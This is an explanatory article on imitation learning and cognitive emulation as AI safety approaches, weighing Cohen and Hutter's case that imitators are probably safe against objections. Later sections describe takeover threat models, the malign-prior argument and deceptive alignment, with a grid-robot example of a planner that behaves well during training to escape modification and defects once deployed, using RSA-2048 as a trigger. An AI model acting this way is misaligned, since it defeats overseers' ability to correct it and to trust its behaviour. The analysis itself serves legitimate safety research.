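# Imitating humans as a way to make AI safe: imitation learning and cognitive emulation

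## What it means to build an AI by imitating people

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task using records of people doing it. Engineers have used it since the late 1980s to make cars steer themselves. The first stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict human writing, is also a form of imitation learning. AI safety researchers took an interest in it as a possible way to limit what AI systems do. If a system does only what a person would do in its place, perhaps it will do nothing much worse than a person would. A related proposal, cognitive emulation, aims to copy how people reason as well as what they do.

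### Policies, demonstrators and behavioural cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the demonstrator, the person or people whose behaviour the system copies, as following one policy and the imitation learner (or imitator) as following another. Nobody can write down the demonstrator's policy, but engineers have a record of the demonstrator's actions.

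The standard example is driving. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a very small neural network that learnt to steer from images of the road paired with a human driver's steering. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data and computing power in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen, read the steering commands from the car's internal data network, and collected about 72 hours of driving. Each training example paired a single image with the driver's steering command at that moment. The network computed a command from each image, and training adjusted its roughly 250,000 parameters to bring that command closer to the driver's. Nobody labelled the lane markings in the images. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about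 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

This procedure is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the recorded situation is the input and the recorded action is the correct answer. Much of the technical literature calls the demonstrator an "expert", and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption behind the word, that the demonstrator acts optimally. The method cannot check this assumption, so if the drivers cut corners, it treats cutting corners as correct.

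It is also unclear what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation, since a driver has mirrors and ears and the network had only one forward-facing camera. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests thinking of a person who operates the machine by remote control, so that the person's outputs have exactly the same format as the machine's. If the person knows things that the imitator doesn't, the imitator has to estimate what the person would do from the readings it has.

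### The loss

Training needs a number for how wrong a proposed action is. For policies that give probabilities, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action, or log loss for short. Suppose that the only options are left, straight on and right, and that in one frame the driver steered left. A policy that gave "left" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36 on that frame. A policy that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training minimises the sum over all the recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*:

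$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here π is the policy and θ its adjustable parameters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, gives the same objective.

This formula measures only how closely the policy matches the record, not whether the car arrives or crashes. The match includes how often people do each thing. Suppose that at a fork seven drivers in ten bear left and three bear right. A policy that gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that gives left 0.95 and right 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.93. So the ideal clone reproduces the demonstrators' variety and makes their mistakes as often as they do.

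NVIDIA's system departed from this recipe, although people often cite it as the plain case. The team minimised the squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's. This amounts to log loss if one assumes that the driver's steering scatters around the network's output in a bell curve of fixed width. At a fork, the answer with the smallest squared error is the average of left and right, but this problem hardly arose because the team kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. The team also found that human driving alone was not enough, because a car trained on it would slowly drift off the road. They therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command calculated to bring the car back into position within two seconds. This meant that the network learnt partly from commands no driver had given.

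### Next-word training is the same procedure

A language model's input is the text so far instead of a camera image, and it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) instead of a steering command. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. If the next word in a recipe after "bring the water to the" is "boil", a model that gave "boil" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that word.

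Next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) spells out the correspondence. The state is the opening context plus every token written since, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. With those substitutions, the log loss for a driver becomes the standard objective for training a language model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) had already set out the same equivalence.

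Text differs from driving in at least two ways. The demonstrators are everyone whose writing is in the data, so to predict well, a model has to infer from the text so far what sort of person is writing. The text is also often a finished product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), points out that people craft much of what is on the internet over hours or days, whereas a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of computational steps.

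Developers can narrow the set of examples a model imitates. In one experiment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the researchers took pairs of good and bad responses and trained a model on the good ones with the ordinary language-modelling loss. They called this imitation learning, and it worked markedly better when they computed the loss only on the response, not the prompt.

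A system trained in this way predicts what comes next by assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and it can imitate people by drawing an action from those probabilities and carrying it out. Some researchers nevertheless treat prediction and imitation as separate strategies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) contrasts training a model to act as particular people do with using a general predictive model to predict what people would do under a stated condition. That condition can describe people unlike any in the training data.

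### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. The system tries actions, something scores the results with a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely, whether or not a human would take them.

Suppose the car earned reward for reaching its destination quickly. If cutting across a car park saved time, RL would make it more common, although no recorded driver had done it. Behavioural cloning would make the same manoeuvre rarer, because training raises the probability of the actions drivers took, which leaves less for any other action. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind rely a good deal on this difference in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They say that developers train RL agents to be as competent as possible, and imitators to be as human-like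 as possible.

Today's leading language models have been through both kinds of training. Developers first train a base model to predict human text and then change it by RL, usually with some restraint on how far it can move. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, described all the cutting-edge language models of the time as RL agents of this type. The restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the new policy π and the base policy β it is

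$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. If the base policy gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new policy gives it 1 in 2, that action adds about 3.1 to the total. An action that the base policy often takes but the new policy has dropped adds nothing by itself. The penalty therefore discourages new behaviour much more than it preserves old behaviour. Behavioural cloning amounts to minimising the divergence in the opposite order, with the demonstrator first, so the divergence is large when the imitator neglects something the demonstrator does. Cohen and colleagues stress that a small divergence in one order does not guarantee a small one in the other.

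Therefore, none of the leading models is a pure imitator. An argument that imitators are safe applies to the base model, or to any system deployed without the RL stage, but not to the chat assistants and agents that people use.

### Outputs, written steps and the inner process

"Imitating people" can mean copying different things. A schoolchild who multiplies 47 by 36 thinks through the problem, writes 1410 plus 282 as working, and gets 1692. A machine might reproduce just the answer, or the answer and the working, or it might reach the answer by actually carrying out those steps.

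Behavioural cloning is meant to reproduce a person's outputs, as are Cohen and Hutter's imitator and the "copycat" that Christiano examines, an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it.

A developer can also train a model to imitate people's written reasoning, not just their answers. The training procedure need not change, because written steps are text like any other and can be included in the training data along with the answers. The model then writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer, which a person can read and check. Plans to train models on human researchers' notes and worked solutions would take this approach. However, a model could write reasoning that looks very human and still reach its answer some other way.

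*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of how wide that gap can be. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic investigated how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A person might judge this by eye or count characters. Claude represents the position along the line as a point on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves. Its training task specified what to predict, but not how to do it. The essay argues that brains are probably just as strange at that level, citing work on cells near the hippocampus that seem to track a person's location with doughnut-shaped structures in many dimensions. If so, whether a machine "thinks like a person" can only be answered for a particular level of description. Brains and AI models may both look alien at the level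 of cells and network weights, but not at the level of steps in an argument.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes imitating the steps of human reasoning. Conjecture wants systems that are good at chess for the same reasons that humans are, and calls its goal "logical" emulation of thought processes. A piece of reasoning can run on a neural network or on ordinary program code, as long as it gives the results that the human reasoning would logically give and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

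Whole brain emulation, unlike the kind of emulation Conjecture describes, would simulate a physical human brain, neurons included, to make what the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". People who would trust an em believe that if the scan and simulation are faithful, it will act as the original person would, and nobody has to understand how. Conjecture objects that an em is still a black box and wants trust to come from understanding the system itself. This is more demanding than measuring a brain well enough to copy it, because it requires knowing how people reason well enough to build the emulation.

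### Four views of imitation as a safety measure

Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction, since no human has ever taken control of humanity and a system that did so would be a very bad imitation of one. Yudkowsky argues that predicting what people write is harder than being a person, so a system trained to do it won't necessarily have human-level ability or think like a human. Conjecture argues that developers should emulate reasoning itself, using parts they understand, to keep the system within a human range. Christiano thinks exact imitation is the wrong target, because a machine that cannot match people in everything may get closest by copying their failures.

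These positions do not directly contradict each other. A predictor could need more than human intelligence to guess the next word and still, when it acts on its guesses, produce only the sort of thing that people write. Cohen and Hutter are mainly discussing the predictor's output, while Yudkowsky is mainly discussing the intelligence needed to produce it.

They differ on more specific questions. One is whether a system trained only on human behaviour stops at human ability (the human-level ceiling argument). Another is whether the resemblance survives in situations unlike those in the training data, such as the ones NVIDIA's car reached by drifting, and how much of that resemblance anyone can prove in advance. Conjecture's plan also depends on whether machines can be made to reason as people do, and whether anyone can tell when they do. Every proposal to keep AI within a human range raises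 the practical question of whether a system no more capable than a person would be useful enough for anyone to choose it over a stronger one.

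## The case that a good imitator of humans is safe

Cohen and Hutter make their positive case in a few sentences. The rest of their paper answers six arguments that imitators would be dangerous, most of which describe a process inside the imitator taking control of its behavior. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, had already raised the idea, asking whether enough imitators, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Readers disputed Cohen and Hutter's manuscript when it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025.

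### The argument and its premises

The conclusion is about one kind of disaster, in which a system gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then causes human extinction or lets it happen. In steps, the argument runs:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
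4. A sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
5. Such a system is therefore very unlikely to cause extinction in this way.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that advanced imitators imitate well, since hardly anyone would dispute the history and most people would grant the claim about extinction. The way training works supports this premise. Suppose that in every situation a model assigns a tenth of its probability to actions no person takes. Even if it is otherwise perfect, its log loss is about 0.11 higher per action than it needs to be, and training will shift that probability back to actions people do take. A better learner makes fewer mistakes of this kind, so imitators should become safer as they become more advanced. Cohen and Hutter expect RL agents that plan over the long term to become less safe as they advance.

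*Just Imitate Humans?* makes the same point about an idealised learner that weighs every possible explanation of the data. One explanation might be that the demonstrators are ruthless planners who would take over the world to reach some goal. The learner would reject this explanation immediately, because the demonstrators never did anything like that.

By the same arithmetic, however, if the model gives only a millionth of its probability to inhuman actions, its loss rises by about a millionth, which would barely affect training. If the model matches people everywhere in the data and departs from them only elsewhere, its loss doesn't rise. So training gives good grounds for expecting that an imitator will rarely do grossly inhuman things in familiar situations, but much weaker grounds for expecting that it will never do one in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and Hutter present the argument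 as a reason to demand great rigour from anyone who predicts catastrophe, and they claim only that safety is likely.

### Three kinds of ceiling

When people say that imitation keeps a system at human level, they may mean a limit on its behaviour (it does only what humans do), its ability (it can do only what humans can) or its motives (it wants only what humans want).

If a system copies an accountant who makes payments for a company, a behaviour ceiling means that it makes only the payments she would make. An ability ceiling means that it could not carry out a fraud too clever for her. A motive ceiling means that it cares about what she cares about, such as keeping accurate books. A behaviour ceiling is much tighter than an ability ceiling, because the accountant is able to empty the company's account but doesn't. A system with her motives and far more ability might do things that only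 a lack of ability has stopped her from doing.

Supporters of imitation rely on different ceilings. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano says the copycat's main safety advantage is its behaviour ceiling: it "never does anything you wouldn't do". *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates imitation among the methods least likely to produce an AI that exploits the weaknesses of other systems, but lists its ability ceiling, at around human performance, as a drawback. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* keeps the motive ceiling but deliberately exceeds the ability ceiling. It proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster as computers improve, to get what amounts to a superhuman researcher whom people could trust.

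Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on the behaviour ceiling because it compares what the system does with what humans do. It allows that the system may be clever enough to take over. For example, an exact imitator of a weak chess player would lose as that player does, even if it could work out better moves.

In the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter, a commenter named Matthew accepted their conclusion but thought the reasoning weak. Matthew argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, so we have no data on what a person would do with that much power. Another participant replied that few people want it, and that someone given 10 million dollars would probably invest it in index funds rather than take large risks to turn it into 10 trillion. The participant also said that people gain power gradually and that a good imitator would do the same. Matthew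 answered that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way, and guessed that more than one person in ten would take the 10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it. Matthew was confident in imitators because of the ability ceiling, but thought it unsound to rely on a system's weakness in the long run.

Matthew is probably right about why no one has taken over, but this does not defeat the argument for an imitator in an ordinary job. If the imitator does what a person in that job would do at each step, the outcome will be roughly the same as with a person. This is true whether people haven't taken over because they didn't want to or because they couldn't.

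The objection is much stronger when the imitator is in a situation no person has been in, such as being put in charge of an army or run as a million copies at a thousand times human speed. We have no record of what people do in such situations, so the argument has to rely on a claim about motive, that very few humans would accept extinction. Both participants were fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, but Matthew pointed out that this is an extrapolation that thousands of years of history do not test.

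An ideal clone reproduces the variety of its demonstrators, including any few who would accept human extinction. If one demonstrator in 10,000 would accept it, about one run in 10,000 would too. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing the demonstrators. *Just Imitate Humans?* imagined a group of happy people who earnestly tried to follow instructions. They would be in a house with a computer, responding at the keyboard to images, videos and sounds.

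### What the argument does not cover

The argument does not apply to systems that developers have modified with RL, such as the leading chat assistants. Cohen and colleagues warn that an RL agent can cause very bad results if its reward differs, even rarely, from what its designers want. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitators separately, so that heavy rules on safer algorithms do not delay the restrictions that matter. Such an exemption would currently cover few of the AI products that people use.

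A faithful imitator is no more ethical than the people it imitates. A copy of a fraudster would commit fraud, and its owner could run thousands of copies. No fraudster or tyrant has ever controlled all of humanity, so the historical premise still holds for imitators of malicious people. The premise that they would not accept extinction is much less secure.

People can also misuse an imitator of ordinary human text. The maker of ChaosGPT, an agent built on a language model, gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, in which someone sets up an imitator to continue a story about a machine that conquers the world. They argue that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so an imitator of that author would at best outline the strategy. As with the chess player, the demonstrator's inability limits what the imitator produces. However, people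 know how to write scams and propaganda, and an imitator could produce both in bulk.

These harms fall short of extinction, and the argument doesn't rule out most of them. Humans have ruled empires and carried out massacres, so an imitator could do the same and still be acting as some humans have. Humans could also lose their influence without any single system seizing it. Matthew worried that in the long run AIs would make up most of the world, leaving people in the position of hunter-gatherers facing industrial societies. The other participant compared this to younger generations taking over from older ones, which people do not usually regard as a great danger to the old. Matthew thought even that comparison showed some risk, since the young can vote to cut spending on medical care for the old.

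Finally, the argument covers only good imitators, and a developer may build a poor one. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) suggests that a system might learn that people plan without learning the limits on how far ahead they plan. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger added that a neural network might pass through a dangerous stretch of training when it had learnt to plan but not yet to plan as people do, "warts and all".

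The post's author thought that moderate errors about human values would not be disastrous, and that complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person. Operators would also control the system's tasks and incentives. If the tasks were manageable and everyone was fairly content, only something very unlike a human would organise a rebellion. This is a reasonable argument if the imitator's errors are moderate, but operators would still need a way to find out whether they were worse.

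### The objection that humans are not safe either

Even a perfect imitator would be only as safe as a person. Wei Dai developed this worry in December 2018 posts listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, and raised it again in response to *Just Imitate Humans?*

Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack these weaknesses. If people gained great power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might give essentially random answers. New technologies could offer temptations that some part of human motivation cannot resist. A clever system could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, even while trying to help.

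One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. It is unclear whether switching the game off would be all right, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Human instincts developed in a world where such questions never came up. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because it could use up resources that would have done more good elsewhere. Dai came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it.

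One commenter on the posts thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. The commenter argued that humans can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures very close to their training data. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said they sometimes fail at the same time, and gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting this weakness in others.

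The objection is serious for imitators because even an exact copy of a person would fail where the person fails, so better training cannot answer it. The copy may also meet such situations far more often, since its speed, numbers and power would make its life unlike a human's. Manipulation could become easier too. Dai notes that a manipulator can readily test whether an attempt has worked, while a defender has trouble telling manipulation from useful information. Someone trying to persuade a person usually gets only a few attempts, but someone with a copy of an imitator could reset it and try 10,000 arguments.

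The usual reply is that human failures are at least familiar, and people have had a long time to prepare for them. Conjecture similarly says that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems within the range of human capabilities. One reader answered that people don't seem to know how to build even a corporation whose leaders behave well, and gave the race between AI companies as an example.

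Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a more precise reason to value familiarity, even though it argues that future AI systems will probably have better values than the average human. It treats AI values as much less certain than human ones, and that uncertainty matters a great deal for the worst cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of human values follows a bell curve, and that values are catastrophic if they fall more than three standard deviations below the average. About 0.13% of humans would have catastrophic values. If AI values had the same average but twice the spread, about 6.7% of AI systems would. Raising the AI average by half a human standard deviation would reduce that figure only to about 4%.

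Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that people will find it harder to predict what an AI with strange motives will do in a new case, but he denies that safety requires humanlike motives. An AI has to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, and it might do so reliably for reasons no human would have, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use while making mistakes no person would make.

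Experience with human failings is a much better guide to a single imitator doing an ordinary job than to a million fast copies of a person. Audits, courts and elections work partly because each person exists only once, acts at human speed and can be punished. The copies would have the same failings without those restraints.

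## The case that predicting humans does not make a system safe or human-level

The case against relying on imitation starts from the abilities an imitator needs, whereas Cohen and Hutter's argument is about how it behaves. If predicting people takes more than human ability, training could build something much more capable than a person inside a system that has only ever produced human-sounding text. Several writers have described ways that inner capability might come to be directed against people.

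### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human writing can be smarter than the smartest of the writers, though people often assume it can't. Text usually records a result without the work that produced it, so a predictor has to reach the result some other way.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer of that line picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. The product comes first, so a model has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. A model that can't factor 8633 and guesses evenly among the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor has a log loss of about 3.18 on that factor, compared with near zero for a model that can. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still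 write the line in an instant, but no publicly known method would let any existing computer recover the factors from the product.

Though Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor numbers of that size, the example shows that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writer's own ability. The same is true of more ordinary text. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate the results. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, because the predictor has to know a person well enough to tell which mistake comes next. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument.

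The list of primes also shows a problem with the idea that an imitator does only what people could do. With a perfect predictor of such lists, anyone could enter a new product and read off its factors. The people who wrote the lists could not have done that, because they chose the primes before they knew the product. The predictor is not really in their situation, since it starts from the product.

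Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text can require more than human intelligence. He also concludes that, because the task is different from being a person, and harder, it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as people do.

The claim about difficulty follows from the examples, but it concerns the skill that training rewards, which a model may not acquire. One commenter imagined a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of its games, as random play would, has shown no such skill. Similarly, a language model can be mediocre at a task that has no upper limit, and only measurements can show how far real models have surpassed the people they learnt from.

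### Whether the predictor thinks like a person

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the essay's comments, agreeing that the task has no human-level cap but disputing the reasoning about how models think. Part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes one theory of this, predictive coding, in which the brain learns by adjusting its connections to better predict the next sensation. Predicting sensory input has no upper limit either. A friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the data behind the detection of the Higgs boson, which requires a brain to predict the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. So it makes little sense to call one task harder than the other, and an unlimited task does not by itself make a mind inhuman.

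Kulveit thinks the limits on a system matter more. Brains and models have a fixed amount of computation and have to use it where it reduces error most. If a schoolchild always forgets to carry when adding, the way to predict the child's answers with the least computation may be to run the same faulty procedure. Random slips are more like lottery numbers, and predicting them would take far more computation than the gain in accuracy would justify. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could give a 20% chance to the next nonsense word someone makes up, and Kulveit answered that no system with realistic limits would use its computation on that. Limited resources could therefore lead a model to use human methods for some predictions and very different ones for others.

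This weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about thinking but doesn't establish the opposite. Another commenter suggested investigating the question by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's intelligence comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. The commenter expected a powerful enough model to have almost no use for such copying, but thought AI would transform the world well before models became that powerful.

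### Goals and plans inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that a good imitator would be dangerous if it contained something more capable than a person. They had to rewrite all six because the originals were long or left gaps.

The oldest argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Some people had proposed oracles because they thought these systems would need no goals. Yudkowsky answered that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to find out and which methods to try. Cohen and Hutter apply this argument to imitators. Good prediction sometimes depends on directing attention well, so some part of the network would do this with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so that part of the network might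 try to take control of humanity to predict better.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the director would have no reason to think its choices could affect humanity. In all its experience, each choice has changed the rest of a calculation, which has then ended in a prediction. A model of the world in which choices affect only the calculation explains this fully, and adding effects on Earth would make the model more complicated without explaining anything more.

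One might object that an imitator needs nothing extra to have the larger model, because it has to understand Earth in detail to predict people, and Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of Earth covers only the choices the director makes. To decide between options, the director also has to know what would follow from the choices it doesn't make, and that takes extra rules connecting each possible choice to the state of a particular machine. A calculation might be able to affect the outside world directly through hardware flaws, but the director would need a reason to try this for the first time.

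This is a good answer to the claim that the director would naturally seek more resources. It is less conclusive for a network trained on thousands of descriptions of how networks run on computers, because such a network might learn the extra rules easily.

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate a person planning must somewhere contain the ability to plan. This is hard to deny, but it is only a claim about ability. Cohen and Hutter describe a version of the argument in which the planning routine then works out that controlling people would serve its goals. They reply that a planning routine does nothing until it receives a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the possible actions are emails and bank payments, the routine returns a list of emails and payments. That list is stored in memory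 as part of a prediction about a person, and nothing sends the emails. The list would be dangerous in itself only if the routine had planned how to reach a goal by writing values into that memory, and imitating a human planner never requires such a plan.

Developers now connect language models to software that carries out the models' outputs. But if the model were a pure imitator, the software would carry out what the model predicts a person would do, so a simulated plan would take effect only if a person would have acted on it.

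### Dangerous explanations of the data

One can also think of training as a search for an explanation of what the demonstrators did. Three of the six arguments are about searches that end in a dangerous explanation.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger expects a network that imitates human decisions to learn a close but not exact version of the planning behind them. Cohen and Hutter express the same worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve this in the best possible way" is often a simpler description than "achieve this as a person would", and the best possible way usually begins with taking control of anything that might interfere.

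They reply that no person has ever behaved optimally in that sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is still easy to distinguish from someone who first conquers the world to make sure the wording is right. A learner also has to explain all the data at once, and an explanation in which people act like people nearly everywhere but like perfect planners in three special situations would be cumbersome. An explanation that is only slightly wrong would not last either, because training scores explanations by how well they fit the data, and an advanced learner will make a small change that improves the fit.

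That last point holds only where two explanations predict different data. A person who plans ten years ahead would probably buy the same groceries as one who plans a thousand years ahead. The missing limit on planning that worried Krueger is an error of this kind, though Krueger allowed that it might be harmless and was very unsure how much it mattered.

In a 2022 short story, the writer Gwern Branwen suggests another wrong explanation that an imitator might adopt, which is that its own recent outputs are the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it expects such stories to go, with the AI taking over and humans dying out. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator's data came from people on Earth, so "people on Earth wrote this" will be the better explanation unless someone has deliberately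 started such a story. If someone has, the imitator is still limited by a human author's ignorance of how to conquer the world, but this doesn't prevent smaller harms. For example, a model with access to a company's computers could continue a story about a vengeful AI by deleting the company's files.

Christiano's argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that a very short program can describe a whole universe, and that intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. The beings could broadcast data that matches what a predictor in another universe has seen, so that the predictor comes to rely on the program that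 contains them. At an important moment they would change the broadcast, and an imitator would act on the change as if it were human behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter think the beings add nothing to the explanation. To match our data, the beings would have to choose at random among worlds that are important and open to manipulation, and happen to choose ours. "The data comes from a random world of that kind" is a simpler explanation than "the data comes from beings who are copying a random world of that kind". Christiano had noted that an ordinary explanation has to specify where in the universe someone recorded the data, which takes many bits. The beings would have to specify the same place, so an explanation that includes them has no advantage here.

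Christiano restated the argument in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He said the beings need not devote themselves to the scheme, since a 1% chance that they attempt it lengthens the explanation by only about 7 bits. They could not know how a program's output connects to their universe, but they could try many signals at once, such as high-energy experiments or patterns in star-sized clumps of matter. Christiano thought that far more programs would read one of these signals than would happen to read a particular camera on Earth. Cohen answered that if the connection is unknowable, intelligence and effort cannot improve the beings' guesses about it.

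*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, suggests that the disagreement is about program length. A program has to use some of its length to pick out a place where someone is making decisions, because most places in a universe are dust clouds or the insides of stars. A universe that evolves intelligent beings supplies the idea of a decision-maker as a by-product, whereas a direct explanation has to spell it out, but it is not clear which program is shorter. The beings' universe would also need simple laws, fast evolution, a lot of computing power, and inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. The former sceptic no longer sees an obvious flaw in the argument but guesses that the problem does not arise in practice. Nobody can run the idealised predictor, and the argument may not apply to approximations of it, such as real neural networks.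 Christiano claims only that the argument is possibly correct for the advanced systems that people will end up building.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a different danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training may turn a network into a mesa-optimiser, a planner with its own objective. If this objective differs from the one that training rewards, and the planner works out that training will change it if it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well until the threat of change has passed, because a changed version might not pursue the same objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

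One example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B on as many runs as possible. It will have five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B on the other three. In that case, anyone who watched only the first two runs would think the training had worked.

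This can happen only if three conditions hold: the planner's objective extends past the next change to the network, the planner has some idea of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of change to end. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly claim only that this could happen, not that it is likely.

Hubinger thinks the argument applies to every kind of machine-learning training, but Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples come from RL, so they construct a version for imitators. An honest imitator would work out what a person would do in a situation and output that. A deceptive one would contain a planner that works out the same answer and outputs it while waiting for deployment. Both would have the same log loss on the training data. The planner might recognise deployment by something that could not have appeared in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the factors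 of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. Finding them is the same sort of problem as Yudkowsky's list.

### Whether the planner would know that it was in training

For the deception to make sense, the planner has to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that nothing in imitation learning leads to these beliefs. Training would produce a planner only because the planner helped with the prediction at hand. For that purpose, the world it models can begin when it receives the situation and end when it outputs the probabilities. It can treat Earth as a source of inputs that it cannot affect. People assume that the world persists and have to act on that assumption to survive, but neither is true of a planner in a network. The planner also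 doesn't need to identify any object in the world as "itself", because it only needs to know what each action leads to in order to plan.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They suggest that the planner need not think of itself as a single continuing agent, since it could learn that its actions affect a series of successors. They also suggest that it could learn about training from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts the prices of technology shares might receive information about current AI and could work out its own situation from that. An imitator of internet text would have far more information of this kind. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may know a great deal about Earth, and deny only that a planner inside it would use that knowledge to judge the effects of its own choices.

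The planner's objective is harder to account for than its knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what would encourage an objective that extends past the next change to the network. The most plausible source they offer is a training task in which actions have lasting consequences. Behavioural cloning is not such a task, because the network learns from existing records and its outputs cannot change the situations in them. A long-term objective could still come from the demonstrators, since the network has to represent people's long-term objectives to predict what they will do. Nobody has shown how such a representation would come to control the network, or ruled out that it could.

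### Whether training would wear the planner away

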